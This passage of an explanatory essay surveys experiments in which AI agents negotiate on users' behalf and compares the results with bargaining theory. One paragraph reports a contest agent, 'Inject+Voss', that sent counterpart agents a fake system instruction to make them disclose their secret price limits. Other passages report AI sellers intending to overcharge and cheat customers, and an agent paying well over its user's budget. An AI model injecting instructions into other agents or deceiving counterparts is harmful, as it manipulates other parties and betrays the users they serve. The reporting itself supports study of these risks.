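Anthropic studied this weakness directly in a sequel, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. They then each sent an agent onto a trading floor to pitch the book, haggle with the other agents and get something they would enjoy in return.

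The participants also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could check how well each agent understood its user's taste. The agents agreed with their users about which of two books was better in 61 percent of pairs, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs. Anthropic reasonably calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but random guessing would give 50 percent, or 22 or 23 pairs.

At that level of accuracy, an agent offered a straight swap between two books picked at random from such a list will misjudge which one its user would prefer about four times in ten. When it does, negotiating skilfully only makes it more likely to get the wrong book.

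Anthropic found that the agents traded well given what they knew, and that most of the market's shortfall came from what they did not know about their users. This suggests a longer initial conversation with users might have helped more than a better bargainer, at least for goods whose value is mostly a matter of taste.

Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. The model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. This supports the result from Project Deal and is in one respect better evidence, because the experimenters varied the instructions instead of relying on what each user happened to ask for. Both experiments used only Claude models and Anthropic's employees, though, so they cannot show how agents from rival companies would fare against each other.

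### Cars, phones and houses in 2025

Project Deal compared only two models, so it cannot show whether the advantage grows steadily with the capability gap. Zhu and colleagues had earlier tested nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, running each against itself and the others with 50 products and five budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. The figures are now out of date, but the patterns are worth knowing.

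OpenAI's o3 got the biggest discounts as a buyer and conceded the least as a seller. GPT-3.5, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, was the worst in both roles. The researchers also tested six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger versions got better prices both as buyers and as sellers, whether they faced each other or DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the study. Because the six versions differ mostly in size, this is good evidence that the advantage rises with capability.

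A good price per deal did not always mean a good result overall. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest profit per sale but lost so many sales that its total profit was unimpressive. o3 also closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. The bicycle seller from earlier, whose limit is $40, would gain $20 from an agent that always sells at $60, but an average of only $17.50 from one that gets $75 and closes only half its deals.

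GPT-4.1 balanced these aims best and earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, the worst model. Most of the other models earned about 9.6 times as much as GPT-3.5, so a seller gained much more by avoiding GPT-3.5 than by choosing GPT-4.1 over one of these models.

The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points. In Project Deal, by contrast, the model mattered almost equally in the two roles. One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues told only the seller's agent what the item had cost, which gave a capable seller more information to use. GPT-3.5 may also have been so weak a seller that any buyer could get most of the available discount.

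Buyers with a weak agent paid around 2 percent more than they would have in a negotiation between equally capable agents, according to *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an account of the study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). That is an extra $20 on a $1,000 phone and $600 on a $30,000 car.

The 2 percent figure leaves out some of the harm. To keep the pairings comparable, the researchers used only 39 cases in which every pairing of models had reached a deal, so the figure excludes any loss to a user whose weak agent walked away from a good offer.

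Outright errors could cost users far more than poor haggling. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, but whose agent bought it for $900. The study's main measure of skill is the discount from the retail price, so this counts as a 10 percent success even though the agent went $400 over the user's budget.

A spending limit would not catch every overpayment. With the study's largest budget, an agent could pay $1,150 for a phone that sells for $1,000 in shops and still be within its limit. A sensible provider would compare the offer with the ordinary retail price as well as the budget, when there is one.

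The study also has weaknesses that newer models would not fix. The researchers did not know the wholesale costs, so they had GPT-4o estimate them, and the calculated profits depend on the accuracy of those estimates. GPT-4o also read each conversation to determine the current offer and whether the buyer had accepted it. Because a budget is not a reservation price, the results show who got a better price but not what share of the surplus each side received.

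Yale University has announced an analysis of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026). The announcement does not identify the models or which did best.

### A larger total and a larger share of it

A stronger agent might benefit everyone when a negotiation covers more than price. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* with more than 30 models and over 5,000 games. The agents divided up items, bargained over treaties, or decided together how to spend a shared budget.

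The researchers measured capability mainly by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They also varied how much reasoning a model could write out before acting, how many agents took part (up to ten), and how competitive the game was.

More capable agents increased joint efficiency, the share of the available gains that the players achieved together. They also took more from weaker opponents. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of models that were already at the frontier when the researchers ran the games.

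Whether a weaker agent's user gains or loses when the other side has a stronger agent depends on whether the larger total makes up for a smaller share. Suppose two weak agents negotiate a contract that could be worth $100 to their users in total. They reach a deal worth $90 and split it evenly, so each user gets $45. One user then switches to a stronger agent, and the deal is worth $99. The other user now needs at least 45.5 percent of the total to be as well off as before. A 48 percent share would give that user $47.52, a gain of $2.52. A 40 percent share would give them $39.60, a loss of $5.40, even though the two users together gain $9.

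Weak agents already realised most of the surplus in Liang and Xu's supply contracts. In such cases, upgrading one side's agent can add only a little to the total, so even a small fall in the other side's share leaves its user worse off. Both users have more room to gain when weak agents do very badly. If the first pair had realised only $60, each user would have got $30, and the weaker side could accept as little as 30.3 percent of $99 without losing anything.

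The type of game also mattered. Treaty bargaining stayed more stable than the other two games when the agents were unequal. The effect of a capability gap therefore varies across markets, depending on what the agents are negotiating about and probably on the rules they have to follow.

More reasoning did not reliably help agents negotiate, although it makes models much better at mathematics and programming. This seems to conflict with MIT Sloan's report that step-by-step reasoning could be highly effective in the contest between agents with human-written instructions. The two findings may be compatible, because getting an agent to think before it answers is different from giving it a larger allowance for thinking. If so, paying extra for longer reasoning would not reliably get a user a better bargain, even when paying for a more capable model would.

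A rating based on people's votes is a crude measure of capability, because people vote for pleasant and well-presented answers as well as clever ones. Highly rated models are also often newer and from different companies, so they differ from lower-rated ones in many other ways. Comparisons within a single family, such as Opus against Haiku or the six sizes of Qwen, are cleaner, and in both of those the more capable model got better prices as buyer and as seller.

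## The view that patience, alternatives and instructions divide the surplus

A better model can get better terms without having better information. Economists' theory of bargaining predates AI agents and does not include general ability as a factor. The split of the surplus depends on how much each side loses by waiting, what each could get elsewhere, and what each believes about the other's limits. Instructions also matter because an agent has no bills or deadlines of its own. It hurries or holds out because its user told it to or because its training made that a habit.

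If this view is right, two equally capable agents could still split the surplus very unequally, and a weak agent with a patient user might do better than a strong agent with an impatient one. A capability gap would matter mostly when the weaker agent failed to use its user's bargaining position.

### The cost of waiting

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two people who take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. The other person either accepts each proposal or rejects it and makes the next one. Both lose by waiting. In the best-known version, money received a round later is worth only a fraction, called the *discount factor*, of its value now. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 values $10 next round the same as $9 now. Both people know both discount factors.

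Take the bicycle, with its $40 of surplus. The seller's discount factor is d₁ and the buyer's is d₂. Let x be the seller's share when the seller proposes, and y the buyer's share when the buyer proposes. A buyer who rejects the seller's proposal gets y one round later, which is worth d₂y now. The seller therefore offers exactly d₂y and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − d₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d₁x. Combining the two equations gives

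x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

If the seller's discount factor is 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.8, x is 0.2/0.28, or about 71 percent, and the price is $68.57. The buyer accepts at once because refusing would bring $14.29 in the next round, which is worth $11.43 now, the same amount the buyer gets by accepting.

If the buyer is the patient one, the seller's share drops to 36 percent and the price to $54.29. Going first matters much less, since the patient seller still gets 64 percent if the buyer makes the first offer.

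Patience matters even when AI agents exchange offers in seconds and lose very little value between messages, because the split of the surplus depends on how the two sides' costs of delay compare. If the same costs were spread over hundreds of very short rounds, the patient seller would get about 68 percent, whoever went first.

The exact shares also depend on what kind of cost delay imposes. Rubinstein proved that when both people pay a fixed amount for every round, the one with the lower cost gets everything by proposing first. An agent that costs its user one cent a round could therefore take the whole $40 from an agent that costs two cents. Such a lopsided result is unlikely in a real sale, so the theory is a better guide to which side gains than to how much.

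### Somewhere else to go

An *outside option* is what a person can get by leaving the negotiation. Suppose the bicycle's buyer and seller are equally patient and would settle at about $60, and a shop then offers the seller $50. The offer seems to help the seller, because only $30 now lies between the shop's $50 and the buyer's limit of $80, and splitting that equally would give a price of $65.

But a seller who expects $60 from the buyer would not leave for $50, and the buyer knows it. Under an extension of Rubinstein's reasoning, the price stays at $60 if the seller can go to the shop at any time. The shop affects the price only if it offers more than $60, and then the buyer has to match it. The $65 answer makes more sense when the talks might collapse for reasons neither side controls, because the seller would then end up at the shop.

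A good price can also come from outside options rather than skill at haggling. An agent that collects 20 quotes gives its user strong alternatives even if it haggles badly.

### Hidden limits

Rubinstein's bargainers know everything relevant about each other. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyzes what happens when each side knows only its own limit, or reservation price. In the paper's standard example, scaled up to dollars, each side's reservation price is equally likely to be any value between $0 and $100. Each side writes down one price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint.

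If both sides wrote down their true limits, they would trade whenever there was a surplus, and the average gain per pair would be $16.67, or 1/6 of the range. But a buyer who bids $1 below their true limit saves 50 cents on every deal that still goes through, and loses only the deals that would have gained them the least. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson describe, a buyer with limit v bids two-thirds of v plus $8.33, and a seller with limit c asks for two-thirds of c plus $25.

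A buyer with a limit of $80 therefore bids $61.67, and a seller with a limit of $60 asks for $65. They don't trade, although a deal would have given them $20 to share. Deals happen only when the surplus is at least $25. The average gain falls to $14.06, or 9/64 of the range, so about 16 percent of the possible gains are lost.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of rules can guarantee a trade whenever there is a surplus while also keeping both sides willing to take part and using no outside money. This holds when the two sides' possible limits overlap, so that a surplus is possible but not certain, and each side conceals its limit when doing so benefits it. In the example with equally likely values, the most that any procedure can achieve is $14.06.

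This limits what stronger agents could do for their users. They may play the equilibrium better, but the theorem already assumes that everyone plays perfectly. To do more, agents would have to change what the two sides know, for instance by giving trustworthy proof of a user's limit. The result also complicates the comparison with trading models, which predict that some good trades fail because one side knows more about quality. Here, good trades fail even though both sides know the same about quality. A failed deal between two AI agents is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

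### Nine models and an equilibrium

Liang and Xu compared AI agents with this kind of theory in more detail than anyone else. In their supply contracts, the seller makes a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60. The buyer must order in advance, and only the buyer knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40. The largest possible surplus is roughly $2,200 when demand is high and $1,000 when it is low. A buyer who expects high demand has a reason to pretend it is low, because a seller who knew would charge more. The agents have ten rounds to reach agreement.

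Liang and Xu told each agent both sides' discount factors, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and gave it a formula in which each round of delay reduced its payoff. They calculated that agreement would take 1.25 rounds on average in equilibrium, where each side makes its best offers given what it has learned from the other's. The agents averaged 2.98 rounds. They nearly always agreed, but the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem doesn't arise here, because both agents knew there was a surplus at either level of demand.

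Capability mattered a good deal for the size of the surplus and for avoiding loss-making contracts. In the weakest tier, 19.2 percent of contracts were loss-making, compared with none for the flagships. These came mostly from two models that do not reason step by step, GPT-4o-mini (36.2 percent) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0 percent). Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is in the same tier but does reason step by step, had a rate of 2.9 percent. In most of the loss-making contracts, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. The buyer has the harder calculation because it has to estimate sales, while the seller only has to cover its costs.

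Liang and Xu's main result on the division of the surplus is that patience accounts for 90 percent of the variation their design explains, and capability for 8 percent. But the four things they varied (patience, model tier, level of demand and who proposed first) together explain only 15.4 percent of the variation in buyers' shares, with patience accounting for 13.8 points. The other 84.6 percent comes from differences between companies' models, which this breakdown leaves out, and from the randomness of individual negotiations.

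A bigger problem is that every model in the negotiations behind the 90 percent figure bargained with a copy of itself. Capability varied between pairs but never within a pair, so the figure cannot show whether patience matters more than a capability gap.

A smaller set of negotiations does allow that comparison. Liang and Xu put OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini in both roles, with these average shares for the buyer:

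| | Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Seller uses GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 37.9% |

The stronger model took more of the surplus in either role. The buyer's share was 17 points higher when only the buyer had GPT-5.2 than when only the seller did. Upgrading the buyer's model raised the buyer's share by 10.4 points against a weak seller but by only 2.7 against a strong one. In the same set of negotiations, changes in patience moved the buyer's share by about 40 points, from 26 to 67 percent. Patience therefore had the larger effect, but the effect of the capability gap was still substantial.

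A model's ability is also hard to separate from its patience. As a seller, GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average against a GPT-5-mini buyer, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 as a seller against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also held out longer as a seller, for an average of 2.46 rounds rather than 2.03. Liang and Xu conclude that the stronger model profits from its willingness to delay. Part of what looks like ability may therefore be patience that the model shows regardless of its user's circumstances.

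Greater patience increased an agent's share of the surplus, as the theory predicts, but by only about two-fifths of the predicted amount. When the seller was far more patient, buyers should have received about 13 percent of the surplus, but in the main trials they received 40.2 percent. When the buyer was far more patient, buyers should have received about 91 percent but received 70.9 percent. All nine models split the surplus more equally than predicted, which gives impatient users more than the theory predicts and patient users less.

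### Whose model it is

A model's developer predicted the split better than its tier did. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen. With Qwen3-Max on both sides, the buyer got 91.4 percent. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that a lopsided result doesn't require a capability gap, since the two agents were identical.

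Liang and Xu then had the three companies' flagship models bargain with each other. Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 66.7 percent of the surplus as a buyer and 47.9 percent as a seller, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3 percent as a seller. Gemini opened by claiming 82 to 92 percent. GPT-5.2 reasoned more about fair splits, and Qwen as a seller tended to answer with its costs plus a margin. The differences between the companies' models persisted when the agents could send only numbers, so persuasive writing doesn't fully explain them.

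Liang and Xu take these results to mean that a company's bargaining style can override capability. They may be right, but a tier is a model's position in its company's product range and does not measure general ability across companies. Gemini-3-Pro also realised more of the possible surplus than any other model when it bargained with itself, and Qwen3-Max wasted more of it when selling to a rival. Perhaps Gemini was the more capable of the two at this task.

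Both theories have trouble explaining the effect of opening offers. In Rubinstein's game, an opening demand that both sides know to be excessive has no lasting effect. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, found that lowering a seller's first price for a camera from $550 to $520 cut the final price by $5 to $15 when the buyers were three older Gemini models. An agent swayed by high opening prices will lose money to any counterpart that opens high, whether or not the counterpart is cleverer or more patient.

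### Patience as a line in a prompt

An impatient user can have an agent bargain as if it had all week, even though their own impatience would constrain them in person. Liang and Xu therefore distinguish the user's real cost of delay from the patience written into the prompt, and test whether users gain by making the two differ.

Patience, alternatives and instructions sometimes divide the surplus, but not always as theory suggests. When delay cost the user a moderate amount, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt exaggerated the user's patience. When delay cost little, describing the user's patience accurately worked best on average for all nine as sellers, but five of the nine earned more as buyers if the prompt understated it. In Rubinstein's game, a reputation for impatience can only hurt. These models apparently waited too long or argued badly when they were told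 they had time, and hurrying them reduced the problem.

The prompt had unusual influence in this experiment because the other agent read the same discount factor and had no reason to doubt it. A real seller cannot tell whether a buyer who claims to be in no hurry has a flight in the morning. Liang and Xu did not test undisclosed patience. They also did not test alternatives, since every failed negotiation gave both sides zero.

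*LLM Rationalis* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) did test alternatives, and its results are much worse for the theory. Pairs of identical agents negotiated over a house, with a seller's limit of $225,000 and a buyer's limit of $235,000. The researchers changed the prompts to vary the strength of each side's alternatives and the time pressure it faced. These changes had little effect on the agents' behavior. Sellers in a weak position still opened very high, and many deals ended at one edge of the range regardless of who had the advantage. With GPT-4o-mini and a full description of the house, the median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios.

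Shah and colleagues used four small, older OpenAI models, so newer agents may well do better. Liang and Xu's agents also had a formula for calculating the losses from delay. Still, a strong position does a user little good if the agent doesn't act on it, so the quality of the model still matters.

### Who writes the instructions

Bargaining theory takes each side's goals as given, but a user has to put them into words for an agent. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) studied how well people do this. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and they earned more if their agents took more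 of the surplus.

Everyone thus had the same goal and the same facts, yet *Agentic Interactions* reports that results varied at least as widely as when people negotiated the same sale themselves. If agents simply carried out their users' wishes, only randomness in the model should have caused this variation. But users' characteristics, such as gender and personality, helped predict how their agents did, although the agents had no information about them. Some of these patterns were reversed in the human negotiations, so a person who haggles badly won't necessarily have an agent that does.

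According to Imas and colleagues, users' measured traits explain about 17 percent of the variation in results, while the text of their instructions explains 63 percent. The second figure may be too high, because the researchers converted each prompt into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and such lists are long enough to fit some noise. The gap suggests that most of what separates a good prompt from a poor one has little to do with the measured traits. The researchers call the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency" and expect it to become a source of inequality.

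They also found that better models made "not much of a difference". This directly challenges the capability view only if some participants had a better model than their counterparts. If both sides changed models together, neither gained an advantage, and there was little reason to expect the split to change.

Vaccaro and colleagues studied the content of instructions on a much larger scale. In their contest, 278 people from more than 40 countries entered agents that bargained over furniture, rental agreements and job contracts. The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and attention to the other side's needs) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own needs).

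Warm agents did better overall because they reached agreement more often. When talks ended in a deal, though, they earned fewer points than cold agents, at least in the rental and job negotiations. Dominant agents lost some of their gains through failed talks. The results fit bargaining theory reasonably well if the other side can always leave.

An agent can also combine rapport with value extraction. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes "Therapist 2.0", which was instructed to build rapport above all else, then use everything it learned to extract as much value as possible. It did well at both. Another entry, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents routinely walked away from it.

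These are correlations, however, and someone who thinks to write a warm prompt may also write a clearer one. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes a more controlled method, in which researchers set each agent's warmth and dominance, for example at 50 out of 100 each, and then check that it behaves accordingly.

One high-scoring entry in Vaccaro and colleagues' contest shows that information and instructions are hard to separate. "Inject+Voss" sent its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their opening, middle and final offers and promising that it would not see the answers. Many counterparts revealed their secret limits as a result. The user's prompt had created the kind of information advantage that models of trading assume, without a better AI model. The trick helped the agent take surplus, but the agent ranked in the bottom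 12 percent for counterpart satisfaction.

### Knowing the other side and acting on it

Even with good instructions, an agent must work out what kind of counterpart it faces and then make sensible offers. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues separated these two tasks by examining why each model fell short of the best possible strategy.

The experiment compared three conditions. The model was either told the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance, told nothing about them, or given the correct probabilities for them based on everything the counterpart had done so far. If the probabilities improve the model's results, it was bad at inference. If only the true values help, its main difficulty was uncertainty, some of which no negotiator could have removed. If the model still falls short when given the true values, it is failing to act on what it knows.

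Failure to act accounted for 98 percent of GPT-4o-mini's shortfall. The model closed only about half of the possible deals and earned less than a trivial program that gave up 1 percent of its remaining room at each offer. For Claude Opus 4.7, supplying the probabilities eliminated 1 percent of the shortfall, and revealing the truth eliminated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.6, 18 percent of the shortfall was due to inference, 53 percent to uncertainty and 29 percent to acting.

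More information did not always help even strong models. Some simulated counterparts hinted at their true stance in their messages, while others kept their messages neutral. All 13 models took less of the surplus from the counterparts that hinted, by up to 6.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led agents to concede too much and pressure disrupted their bargaining. In Kyle's model, by contrast, a well-informed trader would never lose money by learning more.

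TERMS-Bench is also evidence against a strong version of the patience view. Every model faced the same set of limits and the same set of urgent or relaxed counterparts, with the same instructions for each role, yet the largest share of the surplus was nearly four times the smallest. Most of that gap comes from GPT-4o-mini, though. The other 12 models got between 52 and 69 percent, and general ability did not reliably predict which got more. For example, Google's relatively small Gemma-4-31B got 64 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 61.

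Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) found something similar for ten freely downloadable models in five strategic games in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*. Larger models tended to earn more, but the correlation was only 0.37, meaning size accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in earnings. None of the games involved haggling, so this is only indirect evidence about negotiation.

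### Why tough instructions did so little in Project Deal

Anthropic's experiments with its own staff seem to contradict much of this view. In Project Deal, the choice of model affected prices, but requests for aggressive bargaining had no clear effect. In Project Swap, where the experimenters set the instructions, the model again mattered more than the instructions. The studies disagree at least partly because they varied different things.

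Project Deal's users answered Claude's questions instead of writing their agents' instructions themselves, so skilled and clumsy writers may have ended up with fairly similar instructions. Participants in Imas and colleagues' study had to write their own. If this explains the difference, a short interview could remove much of the inequality that Imas and colleagues attribute to machine fluency, and agent providers could offer one to every user.

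The instructions also differed in kind. "Be aggressive" sets an agent's tone but not when it should walk away or how long it should wait, whereas Liang and Xu's discount factors changed the payoff the agent was trying to maximise. Even in Project Deal, toughness may have had some of its effect through asking prices. Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices, which is sensible if those sellers owned better things, but the adjustment also removes any benefit they got from asking for more as a bargaining tactic.

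Alternatives could matter still more. Liang and Xu's two agents could trade only with each other, and any price between their limits was possible, so patience and stubbornness had plenty of room to affect the split. In Project Deal, an agent could ignore an unreasonable demand and buy from someone else. Bargaining theory predicts that toughness and skill at haggling should both achieve less there, which makes it more likely that Opus gained part of its advantage by finding better trading partners. In Project Swap, instructions about haggling could not have helped the agents learn what their users liked to read.

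Whether the model or the instructions appear to matter more depends on how widely researchers vary each one. Liang and Xu's least patient agents had a discount factor of 0.4, so a single round of delay removed 60 percent of the deal's value to them. Very few real users are that impatient. In Rubinstein's formula, with a seller at 0.9, a buyer who proposes first gets 53 percent at a discount factor of 0.9, 36 percent at 0.8 and 16 percent at 0.4. If Liang and Xu had varied the buyer's discount factor only between 0.8 and 0.9, the theoretical effect would have been 17 points instead of 37. The difference they measured between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini was also 17 points. Since real agents responded to patience less than the theory predicts, the capability gap might then have had the larger effect.

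## Which predictions of the trading models hold for AI agents

The trading models predict that weak agents lose more as the capability gap widens, that they protect themselves by quoting cautiously or leaving, that some good trades never happen, that strong agents gain by hiding their strength, and that better-informed traders add nothing to the total gains from trade. Experiments partly support the first prediction and mostly contradict the last. Results conflict on whether weak agents leave and whether good trades are lost, and there are almost no results on whether strong agents gain by hiding their strength.

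All five predictions assume that one side knows more than the other. A stronger agent might instead know the same facts and negotiate better. Either advantage can produce the same prices, so a bad deal for the weaker side is not by itself evidence for the trading models.

### Same facts, unequal terms

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested agents of unequal skill with nearly equal information. Five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek bargained over goods from Craigslist and Amazon, each as buyer and as seller against all five. Both agents received the same description and past prices, but each received only its own price limit. These 15,000 negotiations are probably the ones Yale University announced.

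When Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash bought from OpenAI's o3, Gemini got 11.6 percent of the surplus on average. When o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3, o3 got 61.8 percent. For the bicycle with limits of $40 and $80, the buyer would pay about $75 in the first case and $55 in the second. Neither agent knew more than the other about the goods, so adverse selection cannot explain the difference.

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any of them. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, in which a seller starts high and learns from the replies how much each buyer will pay. If they are right, part of o3's skill was getting information from the buyer. But that information was about the buyer's private value, and the trading models fit private values badly.

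Cosentino and colleagues instead put the same model on both sides of a car sale and told one side how the other ranked the terms. When only the seller had this information, the buyer's result rose by 0.069 on a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is the ideal deal. The seller's result fell by 0.044. The fall could be chance, but there is no sign that the seller gained. Sellers mostly used the information to give buyers what they wanted, without asking for much in return.

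### Losses grow with the gap, but unevenly

The prediction of growing losses fits the results well within a single family of models. Opus beat Haiku, larger Qwen models beat smaller ones, and GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5-mini. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro took first and second place in both roles.

Below them, the ranking is inconsistent. DeepSeek-V3 came third as a buyer and last as a seller. *SocialGym* (2026), which tested ten models on a set of games, found that only GPT-5-mini stood out in the two economic games. The other nine were within 64 points of each other on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, so the best of them should beat the worst only about 59 percent of the time. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came second in those two games. However, several of the ten were very small, and results from weak negotiators may not apply to strong ones.

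The trading models also predict that a weak agent's losses rise with the share of strong agents it meets. No experiment described so far has tested this properly. In Project Deal, Anthropic mixed Opus and Haiku only at even odds and did not try other shares, such as one Opus agent in ten.

### A loss of $5.13 on $40 of trade

Anthropic found that Opus raised a seller's price by $2.68 and lowered a buyer's by $2.45. By a rough estimate, a Haiku user who sells one item and buys another is therefore about $5.13 worse off than an Opus user who does the same. That loss is nearly 13 percent of the two trades' combined value, which is about $40 at the mean price of $20.05.

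Judging from Anthropic's p-values, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from $2 to $8, rather than exactly $5.13, if the errors in the two estimates are independent. The sum also assumes that both users trade the same items with the same mix of counterparts, and that each model has the same effect against every counterpart. Liang and Xu's results cast doubt on the last assumption, since a better buyer's agent helped much more against a weak seller than against a strong one. The $5.13 also leaves out the deals that Haiku users never made.

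Applying the 13 percent to other markets would be a mistake. It would come to about $51,000 on a $400,000 house, but house buyers can look up comparable sales and pay for a survey, and the room for haggling is usually a much smaller fraction of the price. In a shop with fixed prices, the loss from poor haggling is zero. The figure varies widely even among experiments. Stanford HAI estimated that buyers with weak agents paid around 2 percent more, while Haiku buyers in Project Deal paid about 12 percent more.

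The estimate doesn't favour the trading models over bargaining theory either. Glosten and Milgrom's model gives a 13 percent loss if you choose a suitable share of informed traders and range of values, but a gap in bargaining skill could produce the same loss just as easily.

### Weak agents keep trading

In Glosten and Milgrom's laptop market, uninformed customers leave when the dealer's prices get too bad, which limits their losses. But this only works if they can tell that the prices are bad. Project Deal's participants gave almost identical fairness scores to deals made by the two models, so they might well have kept trading even at bad prices.

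Suppose half the laptop dealer's customers are informed. The dealer then asks $350, and uninformed buyers, who will pay at most $340, don't buy. If agents bought for them and nobody noticed the overpayment, each of these buyers would lose $10 compared with not buying, and the dealer would stay in business. The likely result is a steady transfer from users with weak agents to users with strong ones, and the market need not shrink. Other users may be right to stay in the market, since an overpriced purchase can still be worth making.

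*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* provides the best evidence on withdrawal and is the experiment closest to the trading models' setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both the sellers of a repair and their customers, so skill was equal, but only the sellers knew whether a customer's problem was big or small. A cheap repair fixed only small problems, and a seller could do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one. A working repair was worth $10 to the customer, and not going to a seller was worth $1.60.

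In markets that ran only once, customers never bought from self-interested sellers, much as the trading models predict. These sellers asked about $7 for the expensive repair. A customer who expected to pay that price but receive the cheap repair, which works half the time, would lose $2 on average.

When the same agents met for 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and nearly all customers were buying by round 4, although the sellers still intended to cheat them. In one version, customers could recognise individual sellers and should have been able to avoid the dishonest ones. The four customers in each market together earned $55 over the 16 rounds, but would have earned $102 by staying at home. They seem to have looked for low prices and ignored the sellers' incentives.

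That was the worst case. In three comparable versions, customers earned between $103 and $184, so buying was not always a mistake. But the prediction that a losing side withdraws held only in the one-off markets. Customers kept buying when they had many chances to learn from their losses, although withdrawal should be easiest then.

### Most deals close, and failures have several causes

AI agents usually reach agreement. Liang and Xu's agents agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, each model's average agreement rate was between 86 and 98 percent when a deal was possible. o3 took a large share of the surplus and still had the highest agreement rate, both as a buyer and as a seller.

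These figures are a weak test of the prediction that good trades vanish, though they seem to contradict it. In the trading models, trades fail because one side knows more about quality, and neither side did in these two experiments. One-off trade did collapse in the repair market, where sellers knew more.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports another collapse under unequal information. The experiment gave a supplier's agent increasing amounts of information that its customer lacked. In one of two sets of trials, a moderate advantage reduced the agreement rate to nearly zero. A slight advantage raised the supplier's share in that set and lowered it in the other.

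Agents can also fail to trade when no trader knows more than the others about quality. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) had 11 AI buyers and 11 AI sellers post bids and offers for identical goods, a format that human traders handle well. When GPT-5.4 played every role, the market realised only 36 to 67 percent of the possible gains from trade, depending on the round, compared with 79 to 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

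The GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers by one cent and waiting for someone else to give way, until the round ended. Aldridge recounts earlier research in which computer traders that bid at random, barred only from making losses, came close to human efficiency in this kind of auction. Each round stopped after 300 turns, so GPT-5.4 might have done better with more time. But its failures look like the result of holding out too long, not of adverse selection. So the rate of agreement, whether high or low, is weak evidence for or against the trading models.

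### Nobody has tested whether strong agents should hide

To test whether concealment is an advantage, researchers would have to tell some agents which model they face and not tell others. None of the negotiation experiments described so far appears to have done this. The prediction about concealment is therefore untested, and so is half of the prediction about withdrawal, since an agent can't respond to a stronger counterpart if it doesn't know the counterpart is stronger.

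In other tasks, models do respond to information about whom they are dealing with. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025), one model explained mathematics problems to another, and telling the explaining model which model it was helping raised the accuracy of weaker solvers by up to 10 percent. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) reports that 21 of 28 models changed their play in a guessing game when told that their opponents were AI systems rather than people.

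It is hard to guess how this would carry over to bargaining. A weak agent that learned it was facing a strong one might hold firm or insist on an inspection, but it might also give in sooner. There is better evidence on hiding a user's secrets. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a single sentence disclosing a secret lost the user about 0.3 of the normalised surplus when a deal followed. However, even a weak agent can conceal its user's position, which is different from concealing its own ability.

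### Stronger agents change the total

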